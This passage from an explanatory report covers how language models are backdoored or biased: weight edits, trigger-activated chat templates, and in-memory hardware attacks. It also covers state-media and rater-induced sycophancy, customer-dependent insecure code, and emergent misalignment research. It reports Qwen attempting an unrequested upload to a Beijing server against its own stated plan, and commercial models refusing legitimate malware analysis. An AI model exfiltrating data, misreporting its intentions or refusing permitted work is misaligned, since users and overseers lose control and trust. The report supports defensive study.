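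Changing one label in a fixed format is much easier than making a chatbot give a convincing false explanation of a drug, and these were small models. Other work from the same month suggests that tampering can also produce more complex behaviour and work on larger models. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, changed ten neurons, the small units that do a model's calculations, in a model with 8 billion weights that carries out tasks on a computer. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes what happened when he asked it to repair a server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script, though the user had typed nothing unusual. Papailiopoulos had asked Anthropic's Claude to investigate whether such a backdoor was possible, and Claude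 reportedly worked out much of the technique.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, also from Microsoft, made Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights, produce a short marker text on cue. The edit took 332 seconds and changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or some 5,600 numbers. Tanveer measured the side effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

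```
D = Σ p(token) × log( p(token) / q(token) )
```

Here *p* comes from the original model and *q* from the edited one, and *D* is zero if they agree exactly. On eight ordinary prompts, *D* averaged 0.000015, and both versions always had the same most likely next token. Two copies of the older model GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically, apart from the random starting point, differed from each other by 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much, although GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models. Eight prompts are very few, and Tanveer does not claim that the two versions of Phi-2 agree on everything else. A similar edit to GPT-2, which is much smaller, changed its ordinary predictions far more.

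What a direct edit leaves behind depends on whether the inspector has the original. With both files, a program can subtract one from the other and list every weight that changed. In one of Liu's edited models there were 6,144 changed weights out of 1.24 billion, and the rest of the file was identical bit for bit, which ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. Most of the other edits altered nearly every number in one large table of weights by a tiny amount. If *W* is the original table and *W′* the edited one, the difference in such a case has a simple form:

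```
W′ − W = u × vᵀ
```

Here *u* is a column of numbers and *vᵀ* a row, so every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. Subtracting the original makes this pattern easy to find, but the pattern doesn't prove malice, because merging a legitimate LoRA adapter into a model leaves a sum of a few such products. This comparison requires the original model. In one edited table, the change was about 0.5% of the table's overall size, and scanners that examine a single file give much less certain results.

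### The files that ship with the weights

An attacker can add a backdoor without any knowledge of the model's weights by changing the chat template, the small program that joins the messages of a conversation into one text. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds the phrase, it adds hidden instructions before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same output as the original template. The backdoor is in the template, and the unaltered model follows the instructions it receives.

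*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested backdoors in chat templates on 18 models from seven families, using four programs for running models. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a separate test, the models included web addresses chosen by the attacker in more than 80% of replies. Without the trigger, there was no measured loss of quality. The paper suggests that training models to follow instructions reliably may also make this attack more reliable.

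In tests of agents on 3,868 simulated tasks, the hidden instructions got past every defence that the two benchmarks offered. Such defences typically screen what users type or what the agent reads on a web page, but the template adds its text afterwards.

The way people share models gives attackers many opportunities to tamper with them. Developers usually release weights at full precision, which often makes them too large for an ordinary computer. Volunteers then publish quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer digits. Most of these use the GGUF format, which packs the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template into one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Quantising changes almost every weight, so a volunteer's file cannot match the developer's hash, even if nobody has altered the template.

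Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files, and the researchers' altered files passed every scan. Scanners on such platforms mainly check for files that run harmful code when opened. Templates normally contain conditions and inserted text, so the change looks like ordinary template code. The change added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

This is nevertheless the easiest of the four alterations to find, because the evidence is readable text. The researchers counted 3,130 distinct templates among those GGUF files, about one for every 575 files. A platform could compare each template with the developer's version and have people read those that differ, which seems manageable. At the time of the study, the platform did not check whether templates matched the originals.

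A model that passes a check at download can still be altered later. In August 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw software that let a malicious web page take control of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and rewrite an installed model's template without changing its weights. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists a fixed version for macOS and Linux, while Windows users had to avoid an unsafe network setting. No one had reported an actual attack by August 25.

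### The memory of the running machine

A machine copies a model's weights from disk into memory before it answers questions. An attacker who changes the copy in memory changes the answers, but the unchanged file on disk still matches the developer's hash.

The first attacks of this kind on graphics cards did crude damage that any owner would notice. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, a form of Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so intensively that neighbouring cells flip from 0 to 1 or back. They needed to flip only one bit in the exponent of a weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The exponent is the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. One such weight can swamp the rest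 of a calculation, and Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* reports that accuracy fell from 80% to less than 1%.

A targeted false answer is more dangerous because the model keeps working. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware-security company in Portland, Oregon, demonstrated two such answers on an Nvidia computing platform. In one, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In the other, the company vastly increased the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it. Two examples can't establish how reliably the method works, or whether the model's other answers suffer.

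The attack has demanding preconditions. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either the server's data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking and other chores, or its baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then read and write the server's memory directly. These conditions are plausible. In the summer of 2026 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several vulnerabilities in management controllers, and *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, an Eclypsium conference talk by Lyakhov, describes getting around the start-up protection of an Nvidia DPU and using the DPU to attack its host's memory.

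Nvidia replied that it found nothing in these scenarios new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effect depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One of them, hardware researcher Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct-memory attacks, which fits Nvidia's view that the method is old.

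Research on Rowhammer attacks gives some idea of how far Nvidia's reply can be relied on. The IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach, is the main protection against devices that write where they shouldn't. Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on three new attacks, notes that most computers ship with the IOMMU switched off for compatibility and speed. GDDRHammer and GeForge need it to be off, but GPUBreach works with it on because it exploits errors in Nvidia's driver software.

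GPUBreach starts from a program running on the graphics card, so it doesn't refute what Nvidia said about Eclypsium's route, but it does mean that switching on one setting doesn't guarantee protection. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that error-correcting memory, another common recommendation, only slows these attacks and reduces performance by about 10%. Sims adds that nobody has reported Rowhammer in real-world use.

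An investigator who checked only the model file would find no sign of tampering. Restarting the model would probably reload the unaltered weights and destroy the evidence, unless the attacker still controlled the DPU and repeated the change. Better evidence would come from the device's firmware, access logs, or a comparison of the weights in memory with those on disk. Asking the same question on another machine running the same model might also reveal the change. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running, can partly address this problem.

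### Cost, access and reach

| Alteration | Demonstrated cost | Access needed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Under $100 and about an hour (Paxton-Fear) | A downloaded copy and somewhere to publish it | Those who use that copy or products built on it |
| Direct weight edit | $1.74 and 16.5 minutes on average (Liu and colleagues) | The same | The same |
| Chat template | Fewer than ten added lines | Somewhere to publish a file, or a way into a machine that already has the model | Users of that copy or machine |
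| Weights in memory | Under a minute once inside | A network path to the server's DPU or management controller, with protections off | Everyone whom that machine serves while the change lasts |

The first three cost about the same. The main difficulty is getting people to choose the altered copy, and none of these experiments measured how hard that is. Semgrep's essay found no public evidence, as of July 2026, that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

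Attacking a model in memory requires much more access than distributing an altered file, but its victims don't have to choose an altered copy. They could be customers of a careful company that runs a properly signed model, open or closed, and a busy server may answer many people. An attacker who wanted to mislead one hospital or ministry might well find the extra effort worthwhile, while one who wanted as many victims as possible would do better with a popular repackaged file.

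## Skewed sources, developer choices and hidden instructions

An investigator can compare an altered copy of a model with the original, but has no such baseline if the original itself is biased. Bias can enter an untampered model through the sources that dominate its training text, the answers that raters reward, the rules its developer follows or the system prompt.

### Which sources dominate

A model learns the claims that are most common in its training text, so when few outlets cover a topic, the one that publishes most has the largest influence. This favors state media, which publish a great deal for free and which other sites reprint, while many independent newspapers have paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers. Where a government controls the press, it may be the source of much of the political text in the national language.

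The political scientists Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state-media text in open training datasets. Commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases at higher rates than phrases from other documents. To test whether this text biases models, the researchers trained an open-weight model further on state media, and its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English, so testing only in English would have missed the difference. The Chinese government presumably wrote most of the state-media text for human readers, and crawlers collected it along with everything else.

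The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, and they may have been built for web crawlers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about a third of the 450 replies, and 56 replies linked to Pravda articles.

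A chatbot that links to an article has normally fetched it while answering, so those 56 replies, about 12%, mostly reflect search results. The other repetitions could have come from a search or from training. A tester can separate the two by asking again with web search switched off, because a falsehood that persists is in the model's weights.

NewsGuard's later tests suggest that web search strongly affects how chatbots handle false news claims. In August 2024, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about such claims and repeated the claim in 18% of replies. A year later, they declined none and repeated the claim in 35%. Many had gained web search in between, so they could answer questions about recent news, sometimes using unreliable pages.

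Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found far less Russian influence when they tested four chatbots in 2025. Of the replies, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often while casting doubt on the claim. The references mostly came up on narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between this result and NewsGuard's. NewsGuard started with claims it knew the network had pushed, and a third of its prompts asked for help spreading them. Its figure is a fair warning for someone who asks about those claims, but it greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

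Neither test shows that the network has changed any model's weights. In Souly's study, a small, fixed number of planted documents probably worked because no clean text contained the trigger, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with many accurate reports.

### What raters reward

The model that learns raters' preferences during human feedback gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

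```
P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))
```

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores 0.2 higher. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard version, the best trade-off is

```
P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ)
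```

where a smaller λ permits more change. If the agreeable and the frank answer began equally likely and λ is 0.1, the model ends up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model, although no rater asked for flattery.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company judged that this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

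OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had both given good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results. None of its checks before release measured sycophancy. After release, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the earlier version of the model.

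The lisinopril user might have written "ibuprofen is fine with my tablets, isn't it?" and the model might have cheerfully agreed. That error confirms whatever the user already believes, so it would not show up as a bias towards any company or party. OpenAI caught the problem quickly because so many people noticed it. Raters with a mild preference for one medical tradition, or for confident answers over hedged ones, could produce a subtler bias that nobody complains about.

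### Rules that developers follow

Some of a model's leanings are required by law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity, as well as content that is more widely prohibited, such as discrimination. The country's internet regulator must approve each service. Technical requirements issued in February 2024 set tests for compliance. A developer must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

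In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found similar influence in programming work in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), four Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of coding tasks that touched on subjects Beijing treats as off-limits, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2% of the same tasks. Taiwanese independence and the Hong Kong democracy movement drew the most refusals.

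A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma. Vendors can comply in part by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

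The Chinese rules cover every AI service offered to the public in the country and prescribe a political position. The American order covers only what federal agencies buy and accepts disclosure as partial compliance, though it could affect everyone's answers if a company prefers to maintain one model for all its customers. In both countries, officials decide what counts as bias. The American order's only worked example comes from one side of a domestic argument, which makes it a poor guide to neutrality.

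Developers can change their models in response to rules that have not yet taken effect. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Within weeks Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker hacking abilities, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model shortly before releasing it.

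American companies also restrict their models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Hall uses this case in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* to show the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer keeping control. The case also shows that a defensible safety rule can make a model useless for a legitimate task. A user who sees only the refusal may not know which rule caused it.

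### Instructions in the system prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

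In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed the bot its instructions. The update was live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The bot then echoed extremist posts. The company said the underlying language model had not changed.

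If xAI's account is right, the May change was tampering, because the company had not agreed to it, and the July change was the company's own mistake. In both cases a user would have seen an offensive political reply, and only xAI's records could show which kind of change had caused it. Most of the evidence for both explanations is xAI's word.

Publishing the prompts was an improvement because outsiders could now read the instructions and follow changes to them, which they could not do with most rival products. However, a published file is useful only to the extent that outsiders can be sure the running product uses that file and nothing else. The July instructions came through a separate piece of code, so someone who had read only the published prompt might have had no more warning than anyone else.

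### Code that varies with the customer

A system prompt can also expose a bias already in the model's weights. In several tests since 2025, researchers have kept a programming task the same, changed only the description of the customer, and counted the security flaws in the code.

AI models often write flawed code whoever the customer is, so one flawed program is very little evidence of bias. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reports that Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested 18 models in four programming languages and found flaws in 38% of the results. Even the two best models failed on more than a quarter of the tasks. Evidence of bias has to come from comparing the code a model writes for different customers.

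CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the best-known test in November 2025 as *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. It ran DeepSeek-R1's weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for and ran each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no such description and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned industrial control systems in Tibet. Headlines reported a relative increase of nearly 50%, but the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

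The Tibet rate was also the highest of 121, and the highest of that many rates will exceed the average by luck alone. With 250 prompts per rate, the highest could easily reach about 25% by chance. The Tibet rate is above that, but by less than the headline suggests. The pattern across topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive is stronger evidence, as are outright refusals. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of attempts, while Western models almost always complied.

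CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike suspects that pro-government training taught the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and that this affected its code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. DQ Channels' *AI coding risks surface in new model behaviour* notes that the bias also appeared, sometimes in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek built by training Meta's Llama on the larger model's output.

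Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) applied a similar design to five newer models. Its standard system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by a description of the customer. It combined types of organisation with countries to make 27 descriptions, in English and one other language. Its published findings cover the English prompts. One task asked for an internal administration page, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. The last column gives the change between the two.

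| Model | Refused politically sensitive coding tasks | Flaws for a US government user, compared with a neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 54% | About 130% more |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | A smaller increase |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | A smaller increase |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 32% | No increase |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2% | Fewer |

Kimi K2.5 also had the fewest flaws overall, fewer than the American model. Booz Allen attributes the behaviour to how the models are built, including training data subject to Chinese information controls, and Help Net Security reports that the company has no evidence of backdoors or deliberate insertion. This explanation looks incomplete given Booz Allen's own figures, though five models are too few to settle the question. If censorship training caused the flaws, the models that refuse most should probably show the largest change. But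 MiniMax refused far more than Qwen3-Coder and changed less, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks without getting worse.

The sample is also thin because the 2,800-plus trials come to about 560 per model, spread over several kinds of task and many descriptions. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The company is a large US government contractor, and its report recommends that the government block Chinese models by default.

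A second company, the AI security firm Hirundo, then found a similar bias in the same Alibaba model. It reported in October 2026 that 70% of the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% for a Chinese customer (*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*, 2026). *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives the difference as 19%, which is the relative increase from 59% to 70%, a gap of 11 percentage points.

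How much an 11-point gap means depends on the number *n* of applications written for each customer. The uncertainty in the gap is roughly

```
standard error = √[ 0.70 × 0.30 / n + 0.59 × 0.41 / n ]
```

With 100 applications each, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, and a gap of 11 or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 each, the standard error is 2.1 points, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing two customers also can't show which of them received unusual code. That requires a third prompt that names no customer, like those CrowdStrike and Booz Allen used.

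The gap disappeared after Hirundo modified the model. This helps an owner who wants to keep using the model, but it does not show where the gap came from, because the same edit would remove a bias whether it was deliberate or accidental. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour by editing weights. In an announcement about other models, it advertised edits that take 17 minutes.

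Such a gap could arise without anyone intending it. Code that mentions American defence contractors may, on average, be older or come from different kinds of projects than code that mentions Chinese firms, and a model would learn the association. Claude's improvement for government users could be the same effect in the other direction, if its training text tends to link government work with strict security. Whatever the cause, a user whose application gets hacked is harmed, so a sensible buyer would scan the code.

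### The dispute over Qwen's upload attempt

An incident reported a few days after Hirundo's test looked much more like espionage. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another Alibaba model, on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. Cohere had asked for a rule to flag harmful downloads. Instead, the model looked through a temporary folder, checked what file-transfer software was installed, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

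Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents this as a challenge to the belief that a company's data can't leave its premises when it runs a model on its own servers. Kaplan had made the same point by planting an email backdoor in a model. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the same prompt produced a correct rule when Cohere ran it again. A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such attempts in that time.

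Because the behaviour was so rare, Cohere looked for its cause by giving the model the start of its own network command and collecting hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file service was at the top of that list.

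Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. Their objection is easier to see when the probability is split in two:

```
P(suspicious request) = P(model starts a network command)
                        × P(suspicious address | it has started one)
```

The completions measure only the second factor, which can be high even when the product is tiny. A model trained on a vast number of network commands will fill in an address when given half of one, most likely an address that was common in its training data. Cohere replied, correctly, that the original attempt happened without the model being given part of a command, which is why the incident deserves attention. It also published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that one researcher who studied those records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses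 but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to collect user data.

The behaviour may have an innocent explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for finishing. If Alibaba's simulations routinely stored files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company had seen odd behaviour in its own models and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

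Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under that explanation:

```
odds(deliberate | evidence) = odds(deliberate)
                              × P(evidence | deliberate) / P(evidence | leftover habit)
```

The Beijing address is only weak evidence of a planted channel, because a habit learned on Alibaba's systems would also point to Alibaba's servers. The other details suggest a habit. A working spy channel would presumably send the user's files, but this was a test string. It would also need a trigger that detected when there was something worth taking, but the attempt came during an ordinary benchmark task and did not recur when Cohere repeated the prompt. A careful attacker might start with a harmless probe, so deliberate design remains possible but less likely.

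Alibaba could do the most to settle the question, by opening its training environments to inspection. Cohere says nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which explanation is right, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Willison (2025) argued more generally that even when a model's weights are open, outsiders who can't see the training data can't conclusively rule out backdoors in the code it writes. The same applies to American open-weight models whose developers keep their training data private.

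Cohere has its own stake in how people read the incident. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* points out that the company sells models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with free models like Qwen. That is a reason to check its work, and others can do so because it released the records. Zhang's advice that companies treat an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet applies whatever the model's reason for the request. Cutting off the network stopped the request even though nobody knew why the model had made it.

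### Excluding a model by its origin

A government can also decide based on who made a model, without settling the question of intent. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and published in October, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS's reasons were that DeepSeek is based in China and has servers there, that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems, and that anything an official types into DeepSeek's applications could end up in China. DHS also cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and wrote that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

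Most of these reasons concern a company's legal position and the data its services collect, which no test of a model's answers would reveal. They are much weaker as reasons to avoid running the weights on an agency's own computers, where nothing goes to DeepSeek unless the model can reach the network. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI cover that case. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its quality. In Booz Allen's test, the model with the fewest flaws was Chinese, and so was the one whose code worsened most for an American customer.

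Agencies can request exceptions to the order in writing, and the secretary must review it every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order exempts national security systems, which come under separate authorities. It also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, which will be hard to enforce because developers constantly build on one another's models. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. An agency that buys a finished product would have to learn which model is inside it, and then which models that one was trained on.

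## How narrow changes spread to unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment, the side effect that CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1, can be much more extreme. Researchers have trained models on one narrow harmful task and found that they also gave harmful answers on subjects the training never covered.

### Insecure code and everyday questions

The effect was first reported in February 2025, and *Nature* published the full account in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected, but it also gave harmful replies to people who hadn't mentioned code. In the paper's examples, it tells a bored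 user that expired pills from the medicine cabinet might make them pleasantly woozy, and it suggests that an unhappy spouse consider a hitman.

To measure this, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions many times, and a second model graded every answer for harm. The altered GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so 20% is not the rate an ordinary user would see.

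Narrow training on other subjects can also spread to unrelated answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried subtly harmful advice on four small or medium-sized open-weight models. They used the same eight questions but a different grader, so small differences in this table mean little.

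| Model | Trained on | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical, legal or security advice | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | The same | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The same | 25–35% |

When Vetter's team trained the same four models on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

Betley's insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models whose safety training has been removed, so counting refusals would reveal little wrong with them.

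In a control experiment, Betley's team kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The resulting models did not become broadly harmful, so the team concluded that the intent implied by the examples made the difference. In another version, the models gave harmful replies only when the user's message contained a trigger, so the whole pattern of behaviour worked as a backdoor.

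### The persona explanation

Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, from patient teachers to swindlers, and a model learns to continue text in the manner of any of them. Fine-tuning then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the usual one. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that bad examples shift the model towards a more malicious character, which brings its other habits along. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, put this as a question about each training example: what sort of character would give this answer to this request? In the form of odds, that is

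```
odds(malicious : helpful) after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)
```

Suppose a malicious assistant would put a flaw in 50% of its code and a helpful one in 2%. Each insecure example then makes the odds that the assistant is malicious 25 times higher. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. This accounts for the control experiment. The formula is an analogy, because training adjusts weights and does not literally calculate odds.

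Wang's team found evidence for such characters inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on bad answers. In ordinary web text, the feature with the strongest effect on the model's answers had responded mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to normal GPT-4o's activity made it give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the altered models suppressed such answers. The feature's level also separated every harmful model in the study from every sound one.

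OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad-advice training also weakened features linked to explaining and advising, and that restoring just one of them cut harmful answers to below 1%. Vetter's team found similar features in their open-weight models. Strengthening one of them in a Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained on bad advice made 62% of its answers harmful, more than any of the bad-advice training had. Only a fifth of the features the team picked had such an effect, but features picked at random had almost none.

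Those experiments show that such features can cause harmful answers. It is more doubtful that fine-tuning gives a model a single, generally malicious character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the training data in the internal activity of the unaltered model. Answers tended to be less harmful when the question was further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of questions and reported the best layer of each model, and both choices make the link look stronger than it would for a single question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before the narrow training helps predict which answers will become harmful.

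Li's team then looked for a "misalignment direction", a single pattern of activity shared by all the harmful models. The directions in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but the direction in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

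The trained models were also compared with models that had simply been told to be evil, whose harm showed no consistent link to distance. Their correlations averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models, so this is weaker evidence against a persona than the average suggests.

A character should also describe itself consistently, and some of these models do not. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version to choose between descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the security and legal versions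 gave harmful replies to more than 90% of questions when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each, so asking a model whether it has been altered is a poor check.

The persona account probably holds best for models trained on bad advice. It explains the innocent-reason control better than distance does, but distance better explains why some questions get many more harmful answers than others. Both accounts could be true if training strengthens a harmful character mainly in contexts that resemble the training examples.

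### When the spread gives tampering away

Altering a model to give bad advice about one drug may also make it recommend crimes to bored users, and the drug's buyers are likely to notice. If a fifth of the answers to Betley's questions are harmful, a tester who collects 20 answers has only about a 1% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

The amount of spread is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared the rate of harmful answers on the trained subject, *p*_in, with the rate on another subject, *p*_out, across five models and many training settings. The two rates followed

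```
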